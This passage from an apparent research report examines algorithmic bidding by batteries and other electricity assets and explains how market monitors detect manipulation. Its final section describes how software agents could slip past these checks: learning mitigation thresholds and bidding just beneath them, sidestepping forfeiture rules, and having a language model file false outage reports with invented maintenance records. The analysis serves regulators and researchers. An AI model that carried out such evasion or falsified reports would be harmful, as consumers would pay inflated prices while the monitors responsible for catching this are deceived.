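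In Britain, battery capacity grew from about 1 GW in 2020 to 7 GW in 2026, and the government wants 23 to 27 GW by 2030. According to Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), pricing and dispatch decisions for batteries "generally rely on algorithms", with traders involved to varying degrees. Texas had 14.1 GW of batteries by July 2025, almost three times as much as in early 2023. Software could control all of that capacity, but the figure doesn't show how much it currently controls.

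An autobidder's owner sets goals and limits, such as how much risk to take and how much battery wear to allow. The software then forecasts prices, calculates offers and submits them. Australia's market operator describes these systems as bidding and rebidding under preset parameters. This sounds like the optimizers described at the start, which recalculate their offers as forecasts change, rather than a reinforcement learner. But vendors have little reason to publish the details, and the products differ, with some including a human trading desk.

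Owners can override the software, though Eschenbaum thinks they rarely do. A day's bid covers 288 five-minute intervals, with up to ten price bands for charging and ten for discharging. The battery also sells reserves, which limit how much energy it can sell.

### Batteries that bid alike

Eschenbaum's data run from April 2025 to February 2026 and contain 4.1 million observations, each of one battery in one five-minute interval. In July 2025, the market operator began publishing how full each region's batteries had been five minutes earlier. The table shows how closely the timing of rebids matched between pairs of batteries, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

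| Pair of batteries | Before July 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Pairs of batteries with the same software also placed their energy in more similar price bands than other pairs did, especially within a region. This difference grew after July 2025.

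None of this proves that the batteries collude. If a provider's forecast shows a shortage at 7 p.m., each of its customers does best by saving energy until then, so their bids will move together. The extra information also seems to have helped the software serve individual owners. In 21.7 percent of the intervals Eschenbaum sampled from before July 2025, a battery could have earned at least a dollar more by rearranging its energy offers. Afterwards the share was 8.8 percent.

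Similar bids can still cost consumers money. Suppose consumers use 800 MWh in a quiet hour and 1,200 MWh in a busy one. At prices of $90 and $110 per MWh, they pay $204,000. If so many batteries follow one provider's forecast that the prices become $80 and $120, the average price is still $100, but consumers pay $208,000. Eschenbaum derives the same effect in a theoretical model in which every provider acts in each owner's interest.

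### Whose profit counts

To find out whether the software also protected other customers' profits, Eschenbaum looked for sales that a battery could have made at a profit but didn't. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate what the battery's stored energy would be worth later in the day.
2. Take some of the capacity that the battery offered just above the market price and offer it at the market price instead.
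3. Clear the market again with this one change, using a public replica of the operator's dispatch calculation. For the actual bids, the replica's prices differed from the published ones by a median of 5 cents per MWh.
4. Calculate how the change affects the owner's profit and the profits of other firms' batteries in the region that use the same software.

If the software bids only for the owner, no such change should be expected to raise the owner's profit. If it also gives weight to the other firms, the condition becomes

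owner's gain + λ × other firms' gain ≤ 0.

The conduct parameter λ is 0 if the software gives no weight to the other firms' profits and 1 if it gives them the same weight as its owner's.

For example, a battery owner sells 2 MWh at $110 per MWh and holds back another 1 MWh that would be worth $100 later. Selling it now would lower the price to $108, so the owner would gain $8 on the extra sale and lose $4 on the other 2 MWh, a net gain of $4. Three other firms use the same software and sell 6 MWh between them, and the lower price would reduce their revenue by $12. Holding back therefore lowers the owner's own profit, but it is worthwhile if the software gives the other firms' profits a weight, λ, of at least one third.

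Eschenbaum applied the test to 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries between 4 and 10 p.m. and recalculated the market for 49,481 changes, most of them to energy offers. The estimate of λ is the value that minimizes the sum of squared unexplained gains.

The result depended on the provider's share of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. When that share was between about 30 and 70 percent, the estimated λ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1 for both providers. Below 30 percent, giving weight to other firms barely improved the fit, although the sample was large enough to detect an improvement of the size found between 30 and 70 percent. Above 70 percent, one owner usually dominated the provider's capacity, which left too few cases to test. The 30 percent threshold counts only batteries, so a provider could pass it with a much smaller share of the whole market, which includes gas and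 hydroelectric plants.

The most profitable change that a battery did not make to its offers would have lowered the regional price by a median of $1.28/MWh and an average of $2.70/MWh, in Australian dollars. Multiplied by demand in the affected intervals, this is about $5.5 million a year, with $3.1 million for Tesla's software and $2.4 million for Fluence's. In about half a year, JPMorgan received more than six times that figure, in US dollars, in make-whole payments for two plants. But Eschenbaum's estimate changes one battery's offers at a time, and it would grow with the battery fleet. When a battery held back, about 83 percent of the losses this prevented would have fallen on firms other than its own, so a regulator that measures concentration by ownership would treat these batteries as competitors.

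### Testing the other explanations

The batteries might have held back for reasons that the calculation left out, such as private contracts or wear. Eschenbaum therefore worked out how large a constant hidden cost would have to be to explain the bids as well as λ does. For Tesla, no cost could do this in two of the four ranges of market share, and the other two required costs of $16 and $59 per MWh. For Fluence, the required costs ranged from $8 to $28. Eschenbaum compares these costs with a benchmark of $11, but that is only how far the estimated value of stored energy moved when the model's numerical settings changed, so it is a poor guide to the effect of contracts or wear. A hidden cost of $8 to $28 doesn't seem far-fetched, so the evidence is weaker for Fluence than for Tesla.

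Hindsight is a less likely explanation. If the sales looked profitable only because the researcher knows the final price, the pattern should be strongest in bids submitted long before delivery. It was strongest in rebids from the last fifteen minutes, when forecasts are most accurate, and disappeared in bids more than an hour old.

Any extra sale lowers the price for every battery, so a weight on almost any group's profits might appear to explain the restraint. To check this, Eschenbaum ran placebo tests, replacing the batteries that shared the software with groups that used other software, matched on number and capacity. None of 500 such groups improved the fit as much as the real one. Eschenbaum also estimated the weight that owners place on their own other batteries, which should be 1, and found it was about 1.

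Shared forecasting errors could still produce this pattern. If a provider's software overestimates prices later in the evening, all its customers will hold back too much at the same moments. A constant hidden cost can't represent an error that comes and goes, and the placebo batteries rely on other forecasts, so neither rules out this explanation. The fit is also limited, since even full weight on the other firms' profits removed at most about 30 percent of the squared unexplained gains. Because λ was capped at 1, an estimate of 1 may mean that the batteries held back even more than joint profit would justify.

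Eschenbaum also could not see when an owner switched providers, and left out six days of sustained extreme prices, when holding back might have mattered most. The study covers only one market for eleven months. It is good evidence that batteries sharing software compete less than they would if each maximized its owner's profit, but it is not evidence that anyone designed the software to do this.

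### How this could happen without intent or learning

Simple pricing rules can have results nobody wanted. AEMC describes two booksellers on Amazon in 2011 whose software priced the same textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent. The price reached $23 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100.

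For the batteries, the most direct mechanism is a shared objective. Eschenbaum notes that providers calculate offers for a single asset or for a portfolio of customers. If a programmer had the software maximize the customers' total profit, λ would be 1 from the first day. The programmer might do this only because one large calculation seemed simpler than twenty small ones. But a shared objective should have an effect at any market share, so the lack of one below 30 percent counts against this explanation.

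A statistical mistake could have much the same effect. In the example above, the battery and its three counterparts each sell 2 MWh, and each extra megawatt-hour lowers the price by $2. Suppose all four use the same software and always raise their sales together, so that when each sells another megawatt-hour, the price falls by $8. Software that estimates the price response from one battery's records will attribute the whole $8 to that battery. It will calculate that the battery would earn $2 on the extra sale and lose $16 on the rest, so it will not make the sale, even though selling alone would have gained the battery $4.

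The software would then bid as if to benefit the other three owners, but only because it had misjudged its own effect on the price. This might also explain a threshold, since a small group's effect on the price would be hard to detect in the records. No direct evidence links either mechanism to Tesla's or Fluence's software.

Both mechanisms lead to economic withholding, a documented scheme, but neither is a good example of rediscovery. With a shared objective, the designer has already merged the competitors, much as Kell and colleagues did in their simulation of the British market. With the statistical mistake, the software doesn't model how withholding benefits anyone else. Neither is tacit collusion in the usual sense, because the batteries' withholding doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation.

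### Before and after at the petrol station

Autobidders were already widespread when Eschenbaum's data begin, so the study can't compare the market with and without them. Assad and colleagues made that kind of comparison for German petrol stations. According to AEMC's summary of their 2020 working paper, average margins rose by 9 percent after stations adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 29 percent in postal areas with only two stations.

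The larger increase in two-station areas suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped each station judge its customers better, the increase would be less likely to depend on the number of rivals. AEMC describes the result as evidence of tacitly collusive strategies. Still, stations chose whether to adopt the software, and those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

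The petrol study has data on a change over time, but how the stations were competing has to be inferred from their margins. Eschenbaum has data on every offer and can recalculate the price, but has no data from before the software arrived. Calder-Wang and Kim, whose study of American rental housing Eschenbaum cites as the closest precedent, also found that landlords using the same pricing software gave weight to one another's profits. Similar results in such different markets make it less likely that Eschenbaum's finding is specific to Australian batteries.

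However, the size of the effect in petrol markets is a poor guide to its size in electricity markets. A petrol station posts one price for drivers to compare, while a battery's bidding software submits a set of offers at different prices to an auction and has to save energy for later.

### Selling the same power again and again

British storage provides a field example much closer to inc-dec gaming. Britain has one national wholesale price, so a battery in Scotland can sell power at that price even when the lines to England are full. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) then tells it to stop and buys replacement power, usually from a gas plant in England or Wales. The battery still has the energy and sells it again for a later half-hour, so NESO has to stop it again. Ofgem calls this repetitive re-trading.

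Suppose the battery sells 25 MWh at £60 per MWh and buys it back from NESO at £55. It makes £125 and keeps all its energy. NESO pays a gas plant £90 per MWh for the replacement, so it spends £875 after subtracting the battery's payment. If this happens in six half-hours, the battery makes £750 without discharging, and NESO spends £5,250.

NESO estimates that re-trading raised its costs by about £99 million in the year to March 2026, up from £64 million the year before. NESO identified re-trading by looking for storage that had been told to stop and then increased its planned output for a later period within twelve hours. This method can count increases that had other causes and miss re-trading that happens later.

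Existing rules don't prohibit re-trading. An optimizer that responds to the national price will do it automatically, with no plan to worsen congestion. But in inc-dec gaming, the trader sells because it expects the operator to pay it to stop. Ofgem says it would probably be market manipulation to run an otherwise uneconomic plant in order to worsen congestion and profit from the payments.

Software could easily cross that line. If an optimizer's inputs include a congestion forecast and its objective includes the profit from buying back, it will move sales into the hours when NESO is likely to stop them. Ofgem tells storage owners to have safeguards against this, which shows that it considers the behavior plausible, but it doesn't report a case of software doing it.

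Most of the £99 million probably has little to do with autobidders. Pumped storage, which stores energy by moving water uphill, accounted for about 80 percent of the cost over two years, and the practice is many years old. But the monthly cost from batteries rose from £90,000 in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026, as more and larger batteries connected behind congested lines. About 77 percent of the battery cost came from units with contracts to provide fast reserves. Those contracts require a battery to keep its charge within a set range, so a battery that NESO has just stopped may need to sell again to avoid a penalty.

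### Baselines: a warning, not yet a case

Households can also be paid for using less power at busy times. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025), a review by Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, warns that software could raise these households' baselines. The government published the full report on September 8, 2026.

According to 凤凰网's *英国拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Bloomberg's coverage, the review describes how this could work in Britain's Demand Flexibility Service. If the operator usually asks for reductions at 7 p.m., software could raise the baseline by making heat pumps or home batteries use extra power at that hour on earlier days. The review argues that people already manipulate markets, but AI could do so quickly, continuously and at scale. It also warns of tacit collusion between independent AI agents.

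The article's headline says that AI is already doing this, but the passages it quotes are warnings. It gives no example of a household or company whose software raised a baseline, and no estimate of the cost. *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, which Yu published in June 2026, says that the review drew on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and over 40 interviews. These sources can show what people in the industry have noticed or fear, but not how often software raises baselines. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) presents highly autonomous agents throughout the energy system as an illustrative future scenario and asks whether current market rules would still work.

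People have already used this scheme without AI. Utility Week's *Demand Flexibility Service was vulnerable to 'gaming'* (2023) found that customers deliberately increased their consumption in the hours before they were due to cut it. Grimwood (2026), in *All about that baseline*, reported that an unexpected surge in the costs associated with letting virtual power plants trade flexibility had led to action to close some loopholes. A virtual power plant is a large group of small devices, such as home batteries, that a company operates together. Inflated baselines could explain the surge, but so could legitimate growth or a poor formula.

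As with the factory described earlier, software would have to plan beyond a single day to find the scheme. Suppose a baseline is the average of ten earlier evenings. Charging a home battery with an extra 2 kWh at 7 p.m. each evening, instead of overnight, costs 10p more per kWh, or £2 over the ten evenings. If the household receives £1 for each kWh it saves, the inflated baseline adds £2 to its payment for one event. The scheme breaks even after one event and makes money from the second if the baseline stays high. An optimizer that plans several weeks ahead and has the baseline formula in its model could find the scheme without any learning.

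### What bids can reveal about learning

Field data have an advantage over every simulation described here because real firms chose the software, its objective and the markets it trades in. The data can show that a battery withheld capacity, that its owner lost money by doing so and who benefited, but not how the software arrived at that behavior. The same offers could result from a shared objective, a faulty forecast, a cautious setting chosen by the owner or a strategy learned by trial and error.

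Bidding software that learns has to experiment, so its record should contain odd offers that lost money, followed by more frequent use of profitable ones. It should also need some time to adjust after a rule change. The batteries Eschenbaum studied began to bid more alike when the operator published new data in July 2025, but a fixed formula that used those data would also have changed its bids. Abada and Lambin had Tesla's Autobidder in mind when they simulated batteries that reach high prices by experimenting too little. Nobody can tell from public bids alone whether Autobidder experiments at all.

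Vendors' release records would help distinguish programmed changes in bidding from learned ones. If all of a provider's batteries changed their behavior on the day of an update, the change probably came from the new version. If they drifted towards higher offers while the program stayed the same, learning from recent data would be a more likely cause. This comparison could still mislead if a vendor trains its software in a simulator before installing it, because the update could contain a strategy that no programmer wrote.

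## How market monitors detect manipulation

Regulators have more evidence than the public bids used in the Australian battery study. They can see a trader's contracts and financial positions, question its employees and read its messages. Many grid operators also run automatic tests before the market clears, which stop some attempts to raise the price. Investigators have to find the rest in the trading records.

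US markets have two layers of supervision. Each grid operator has a market monitor, either an internal department or an outside firm, and federal rules require the monitor to refer suspected violations to FERC privately. FERC has also had its own surveillance division since 2012. In the European Union, an agency called ACER collects trading data from all member countries, while national regulators investigate most cases and set the fines. Ofgem supervises Britain's market, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) supervises Australia's.

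### Could the seller raise the price?

US sellers need FERC's permission before they can charge market prices, and FERC's *Horizontal Market Power* lists two initial screens for applicants. One measures the company's market share, and the other checks whether it is a pivotal supplier. A company that passes both can still become pivotal for an hour when a transmission line reaches its limit, so operators repeat the pivotal supplier test as part of clearing the market.

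The usual measure is the residual supply index (RSI):

RSI = (total supply − supply of the largest sellers) / demand.

If the index is below 1, those sellers are pivotal. In the original two-node market, node 2 needs 800 MWh and can get 1,000 from plant 2 and 500 over the line. Without plant 2 the index is 500/800, or 0.63.

Now suppose five companies share plant 2's capacity, with 320, 260, 180, 140 and 100 MWh, and other sellers own the power coming over the line.

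| Largest sellers removed | Supply left | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 MWh | 1.88 |
| One | 1,180 MWh | 1.48 |
| Two | 920 MWh | 1.15 |
| Three | 740 MWh | 0.93 |

The three largest companies here are pivotal together, but the two largest are not, and neither is any single company. This market therefore fails the three-pivotal-supplier test, which California applies automatically to local congestion. Similarly, CAISO found in its own data that the market looked competitive much more often with one or two sellers removed than with three.

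PJM applies the test to one company at a time, removing that company and the two largest sellers. The company with 100 MWh passes because the remaining sellers have 820 MWh to meet a demand of 800 MWh, but the other four companies fail.

Testing a market with three sellers removed guards against a small group that learns not to compete, but it can also restrain companies that would have competed anyway. When FERC approved changes to California's local test in 2012, it ordered CAISO's panel of outside experts to report back. *Report on the Appropriateness of the Three Pivotal Supplier Test* (Bushnell, Harvey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed both the test and its alternatives. A test's result also depends on what counts as supply. Alberta's market monitor (Alberta MSA, 2012) calculated companies' market shares from both monthly and hourly capacity figures.

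A local test that starts from congestion can miss market power that extends across a whole region, because suppliers can have that power even when no transmission line is full. CAISO (2019) discussed hours in 2018 when California's entire day-ahead market failed the three-pivotal-supplier test, and warned that this could become a bigger problem as supply tightened.

### Did the offer move the price?

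A pivotal seller may still offer at cost, so PJM and California replace the offer of a seller that fails the pivotal supplier test only if its cost-based offer is lower. New York and New England apply two tests before replacing an offer. The conduct test compares the offer with a reference level, an estimate of what the plant's owner would offer in a competitive market. The impact test clears the market again with the reference level in place of the offer and measures how much the price changes. The operator replaces the offer only if it exceeds the reference level by more than a set threshold and the price change exceeds another.

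| Where the threshold applies | Offer exceeds the reference level by | Offer raises the price by |
|---|---|---|
| New York and New England, in general | 300% or $100/MWh, whichever is lower | 200% or $100/MWh, whichever is lower |
| New England, behind a congested line | 50% or $25/MWh, whichever is lower | 50% or $25/MWh, whichever is lower |

If plant 2 has a reference level of $40 and offers at the $1,000 cap, it fails both tests, and the software replaces the offer with $40 before setting the price. But an offer of $140 passes the general conduct test because it is exactly $100 above the reference level. The plant's profit is then $30,000 an hour on its 300 MWh. Under New England's stricter thresholds, the highest offer it could make without being mitigated is $60, for a profit of $6,000 an hour. Automatic mitigation therefore limits the profit a pivotal seller can make from withholding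 but does not eliminate it.

Operators leave this margin because the reference level is only an estimate. If the price of gas jumps overnight, a strict limit could force a plant to sell below cost. New York's grid operator often bases the estimate on the plant's own accepted offers over the previous 90 days. It counts only competitive periods, since a seller could otherwise push up its reference level by raising its offers a little each week.

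The tests also cover some technical details in an offer. In New York, a plant fails the conduct test if it adds more than three hours to its minimum running time. JPMorgan's attempt to turn a four-hour commitment into 20 hours would have far exceeded that limit. A conduct test that covered only energy prices would not have detected it.

### Trades that lose money on purpose

The next checks come after the market has cleared. One of them is automatic and applies to traders who hold transmission rights and also place virtual bids. Under this forfeiture rule, the operator takes back the profit on the rights if three conditions hold:

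1. The trader's virtual bids add substantially to the flow on a congested line.
2. The extra congestion makes the trader's rights more valuable.
3. The price gap that the rights pay for is wider in the day-ahead market than in real time.

PJM and California have both used 10 percent of the line's limit as the threshold for the first condition. In the earlier example, a trader with rights to 400 MWh placed a virtual bid for 30 MWh at the far end of a 500 MWh line. The bid is 6 percent of the limit, so the trader would keep the $8,000 from the rights. A 60 MWh bid would exceed the threshold, and the trader would forfeit any income from the rights above what it had paid for them. It would also still lose $1,200 on the virtual bid.

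The rule doesn't require proof of intent, so it works quickly, but it can penalize a trader who had a good reason for both positions. A trader can easily avoid the rule if they can profit from a contract that the grid operator doesn't settle, such as a power future on a commodity exchange.

FERC can see many of those contracts. According to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), the organized markets send it about 39 gigabytes of bids, offers and results every day. FERC also has data from exchanges on physical trades, information on large traders' financial positions, and the electronic tags that record transfers of power between regions. Each month, its staff run 160 screens and dashboards that cover more than 44,000 pricing points.

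Staff look for losing trades with a hidden purpose by checking for transmission rights and futures that settle at points where the same company also makes virtual trades, generates power or buys it. A losing position is suspicious if it moves the price in the direction that helps a much larger position. The trader in the example would probably stand out if it placed its losing bid every day.

A hedge can look the same as manipulation. FERC's staff noticed a company placing virtual bids to buy power at two trading hubs in the central United States while holding much larger transmission rights that gained if prices there rose. All of its virtual trades that month were in the same direction, and the pattern had lasted a long time. After a phone call and a review of the company's records, staff found that it had contracts to buy the output of certain power plants and was hedging against price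 differences, so they closed the inquiry.

Staff look for bids like JPMorgan's by comparing each plant's make-whole payments with those of similar plants. This can flag a plant whose offers are close to its real costs. One such gas plant received more in make-whole payments in a month than any other generator. It had offered part of its output at almost twice its reference level, which suggested inflated offers, but the owner hadn't updated that level.

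Other screens look for power scheduled in a circle, physical trades that move an index in favor of a larger financial position, and unusual behavior by batteries and customers who sell demand reductions. In February 2026, FERC said its screening was "informed by past manipulations" and by its analysts' own observations. The screen for circular schedules, for example, is clearly based on Enron's Death Star strategy.

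FERC now relies on this surveillance system enough to have dropped an older rule that required sellers in the western states to justify, after the sale, any price above a "soft" cap. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council’s Soft Price Cap* reports that FERC abolished the requirement after finding that its surveillance could detect misconduct earlier and more thoroughly than the sellers' filings.

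Some of the data still arrive slowly. Outside the organized markets, staff look for market power by comparing prices with demand, weather and prices at nearby hubs. They rely partly on sales reports that companies file a month after each quarter ends, so a sale on January 1 may not appear until the end of April.

### Outages, rebids and steady prices

An owner who wants to withhold capacity can claim that a plant has broken down. To check the claim, a monitor can compare the outage report with the plant's maintenance records, its output before and after the reported outage, and the profit its owner made elsewhere. Sometimes the motive lies outside the power market. Stronghold Digital Mining admitted that it had failed to offer all of a Pennsylvania plant's capacity to PJM because it was using the power to mine cryptocurrency. Its penalties and repayment of profits totaled about $1.4 million.

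Two companies called Sonoran West Solar Holdings settled a similar case about inaccurate reports to CAISO of battery outages and of how much energy their batteries held at the start of the day. They agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and give up $2.9 million. Both cases began with a referral from a market monitor.

In Australia, the AER pays close attention to rebids. Each must include a brief reason that the AER can verify. If a generator moves 200 MW to its highest price band at 6:50 p.m. because of "a change in forecast demand", the AER can check whether and when the forecast changed. It is harder to prove that a plausible reason was not the real one. In 2011 a federal court dismissed the AER's case against Stanwell, a Queensland generator, over rebids from February 2008.

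Collusion is harder to screen for, because there may be no losing trade or false report to find. A common approach is to look for prices that are both high and unusually steady, since sellers who cooperate tend to avoid changes that a rival might mistake for undercutting. This screen divides the standard deviation of the price by its average. Suppose the evening price at node 2 is $42, $55, $38 and $65 on four days with similar demand. The average is $50 and the ratio is 0.21. If the prices are $79, $80, $81 and $80 instead, the average rises to $80 and the ratio falls below 0.01.

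A low ratio is only a reason to look further. A single pivotal plant that offers at $140 every day produces perfectly steady prices too. Offers can also move together because every gas plant pays the same price for fuel. An investigator would then need to check whether sellers passed up profitable sales and whether they responded when someone undercut them.

The areas of electricity surveillance that FERC lists in its 2025 report mostly concern one company's trades and how those trades relate to each other. The list doesn't include parallel offers by rival companies, but FERC's screens are secret, so staff may look for such offers too.

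### From an alert to an investigation

Most alerts have an innocent explanation. Staff first check whether weather, fuel prices or a line outage explains the alert. If concerns remain, they record a surveillance review and open an inquiry into the most worrying cases. The table shows the results for electricity from October 2024 to September 2025.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Surveillance reviews | 1,920 |
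| Inquiries opened | 36 |
| Inquiries referred to investigators | 10 |
| Inquiries closed without referral | 21 |
| Inquiries still open | 5 |

About one review in 190 led to a referral. The number of alerts is not public because FERC stopped reporting it that year, when it switched from fixed screens to adjustable dashboards.

Market monitors supplied more of the investigators' work, making 22 referrals, 16 of which led to investigations that FERC opened that year. FERC opened 24 investigations in all, including some outside electricity, and at least 11 concerned possible manipulation. It also settled 11 other investigations for a total of $36.6 million, including $22.8 million in penalties, and closed 17 without further action. FERC has since issued its 20th annual enforcement report (November 2026), which emphasizes fraud and manipulation that raise consumers' energy costs.

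Investigations rely much less on statistics than surveillance does. FERC's lawyers request data and documents, interview employees and take sworn testimony. If they think they have found a violation, they give the company their preliminary findings and let it respond. They then usually try to settle before asking the commissioners to order a penalty.

The cases that FERC closed in 2025 show how hard it is to get from a suspicious pattern to a violation. Several looked very much like schemes from the historical record:

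- A company sold large volumes of virtual power, which may have lowered day-ahead prices and benefited a large financial position. After testimony and extensive data analysis, staff decided that they would struggle to prove manipulation.
- A transmission owner reduced the stated capacity of its own lines while holding congestion rights that could gain from this. Staff found too little evidence of intent.
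- A customer paid for reducing demand ran its own generator on a schedule that might have inflated its baseline. Staff again found too little evidence.
- A wind farm's high offers in an area with limited export capacity might have benefited its owner's other plants. Employees testified, and staff concluded that the offers were a mistake.

Some of these companies were probably innocent, but investigators couldn't tell from the trades alone in any of these cases. In the older cases, evidence from the traders themselves often settled the question. FERC had JPMorgan's own spreadsheet of expected profits, for example, and recordings of the phone calls behind BP's sham trade.

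### How the best-known cases came to light

Enron's schemes became public through memos its lawyers wrote in December 2000, which named and explained them. FERC obtained the memos during its investigation and published them in May 2002, about two years after prices began to climb. CAISO had noticed some of the trades when they happened, and after the memos were published it searched its records for the trades they described.

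Market monitors were quicker to spot schemes that produced unusual payments. Monitors in California and the Midwest alerted FERC to JPMorgan's bids, and the company settled in July 2013, almost three years after the first strategy began. PJM's monitor noticed Powhatan's offsetting trades in the summer of 2010, while Powhatan was still making them, but FERC didn't order a penalty until 2015.

The case against Dynegy, a generating company, began in May 2015, when three complaints challenged the price set in a Midwestern auction that pays plants to be available in the coming year. A federal appeals court sent FERC's first decisions back to the agency in 2021, and FERC's enforcement staff reported on Dynegy's conduct the following year. In 2025, ten years after the auction, Dynegy agreed to pay $38 million to companies that bought more in the auction than they sold.

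Even a case that FERC considers flagrant can take years. In April 2026, it ordered six affiliated companies, known as American Efficient, to pay $722 million in penalties and return nearly $410 million in profits over what it called a "worthless paper-shuffling scheme". The investigation had begun nearly five years earlier, according to the National Law Review. The total of about $1.1 billion is roughly 30 times the combined amount from all the investigations FERC settled in fiscal 2025.

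European cases can be slow too. The British generator InterGen agreed in 2020 to pay £37 million for giving the grid operator misleading information about its plants on four days in 2016.

*Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026) reported in November on a more recent case in Austria. Two years earlier, the grid operator APG had too much power on its network and needed companies to reduce output or increase consumption at short notice. So few were available that APG had to accept the last offer, at €15,000 per MWh, and the other accepted sellers received the same price. This cost APG about €5 million.

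APG found the offer suspicious and passed the case to the national regulator, E-Control. After two years, E-Control concluded that the company had made the offer with abusive intent. Some of the flexibility the company had described did not exist, and neighboring countries had to absorb part of the imbalance.

E-Control took the company's clean record and cooperation into account and fined it €200,000. The fine, which is not yet final, is 4 percent of the €5 million the episode cost APG, although much of that money went to other sellers. Neither APG nor E-Control has named the company, which is still allowed to trade in the balancing market. APG added the €5 million to its network costs, so Austrian customers have already paid it through their bills.

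A memo, an unusual payment or an absurd price exposed each of these cases, so none required a sophisticated screen. Proving the manipulation took longer than detecting it. A scheme that moves prices by a dollar or two and leaves no memo would be much less likely to appear on this list.

Nobody can count the schemes that monitors have missed, but statisticians can sometimes estimate the total by comparing two independent searches. If one monitor found 20 schemes, another found 10, and five were on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 10 / 5, or 40 schemes, of which 15 remain undiscovered. But market monitors and FERC don't search independently, because they use much of the same data and look for many of the same patterns. Schemes that neither knows how to look for would be missing from both lists, so the true total could be far higher than the estimate. A year with few penalties could mean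 that traders behaved well or that they had found new schemes that monitors didn't detect.

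## Would these tools catch AI-driven versions?

Most of these tools examine offers, payments and positions, so they work the same way whether a person or a program placed the bid. If software finds that plant 2 is pivotal and offers the plant's power at $1,000, automatic mitigation still cuts the offer to $40. Plain withholding by a pivotal plant should be as easy to stop as before. Detection is harder when an agent stays just inside a published limit, takes small gains in many places, or raises prices alongside rivals without an agreement.

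### Schemes that leave the same traces

Rebate trades and make-whole bidding produce payments that stand out. PJM's monitor noticed Powhatan's offsetting trades within a summer, and a program placing the same trades would leave the same record.

FERC's comparison of make-whole payments between similar plants would probably catch the first firm whose software learned JPMorgan's scheme, but it could fail if several firms bought the same software. If four similar plants each receive $20,000 a month and a fifth starts to receive $200,000, the fifth stands out. But if all five use software that has found the scheme, each receives $200,000 and none looks unusual, so staff would have to compare the payments with those of earlier years to detect it.

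A language model with access to the outage and scheduling forms could report a false breakdown or invent customers, which a program that chooses only prices and quantities can't do. Monitors can compare reported consumption with meter readings, and reported breakdowns with maintenance records. The maintenance records are less reliable, because a language model can easily write a plausible one for every false breakdown, so a monitor should trust physical measurements more than paperwork.

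Inc-dec gaming is easier to recognize at a fuel-burning plant than at a battery. The old 50 MWh plant offered power at $10 that cost $60 to produce, which looks odd to any monitor that knows the price of fuel. A battery burns no fuel, and the value of its stored energy depends on a forecast. A British battery that sells into congestion on purpose can therefore submit the same bids as one that follows the national price.

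Inflated baselines are hard to see in a single home because an extra 2 kWh at 7 p.m. could be a load of laundry. But software that added 2 kWh in each of 10,000 homes would raise consumption by 20 MWh. The operator could detect the increase by comparing those homes with similar ones outside the program on the days before a paid reduction.

### Learning a limit by hitting it

Operators publish the thresholds that trigger mitigation, so a trader or a language model can read them. A reinforcement learner can find them from its profits alone. Kell and colleagues likewise had their simulated generator learn only from its own experience, because real companies know little about their rivals' bids.

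Plant 2 has a cost and a reference level of $40, and it sells 300 MWh an hour at node 2. Under New York's general thresholds, the operator replaces the plant's offer only if it is more than $100 above the reference level.

| Offer | Operator's response | Price at node 2 | Plant 2's hourly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Accepts it | $40 | 0 |
| $90 | Accepts it | $90 | $15,000 |
| $140 | Accepts it | $140 | $30,000 |
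| $150 | Replaces it with $40 | $40 | 0 |
| $1,000 | Replaces it with $40 | $40 | 0 |

An agent starts at $40 and raises its offer by $10 a day. Each increase adds $3,000 to its hourly profit until the offer reaches $140 on the tenth day. On the eleventh day it offers $150, the operator substitutes $40, and the profit disappears. The agent goes back to $140 and stays there, apart from occasional experiments. It has learned the conduct threshold without any information about mitigation, and the operator's records show little more than one rejected offer.

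A human trader could do the same, but software can easily repeat the search at every plant and start again whenever the rules change. In the simulation of the western US grid described earlier, one of the two dominant generators settled just under the operator's limit, but the other stayed well below it, so the limit may have had little effect on their choices.

*Collusion Strategy Investigation and Detection for Generation Units in Electricity Market* (Razmi, Oloomi Buygi and Esmali Falak, 2021) simulated generators that faced a related trade-off between a larger profit from collusion and a lower risk of detection. The detector became less accurate as the generators' bids approached the competitive level, so a firm could reduce its risk of detection by accepting a smaller profit.

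Operators could make the threshold less predictable. If the limit for plant 2 were a random amount between zero and $100 above the reference level each day, an offer x dollars above cost would earn an average of

300x × (1 − x/100).

This peaks when x is 50, at $7,500, a quarter of what the agent earned with a fixed limit. But honest sellers would suffer too. If the plant's fuel cost rose by $30 overnight and the operator hadn't yet updated the reference level, an offer at cost would fail the test on 30 percent of days, and on those days the plant would have to sell at a loss.

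A fixed limit helps investigators because offers pile up beneath it. The owner of a plant whose costs follow the price of gas has no reason to offer exactly $100 above the plant's reference level for three months. An agent could hide the pattern only by lowering some of its offers. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2023), in *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, warn that firms adapt once they know which screens an agency uses. They conclude that the best screens are those that are expensive to evade.

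An agent could evade the forfeiture rule for virtual bids just by minimizing its losses, without knowing that the rule exists. In the earlier example, any bid above 20 MWh filled the line and doubled the price at node 2, but the rule applied only above 50 MWh. Each megawatt-hour bid loses $20, so an agent that maximizes profit would bid 21 MWh. It would lose $420 on the bid and collect $8,000 on its transmission rights.

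### Small gains and unfamiliar schemes

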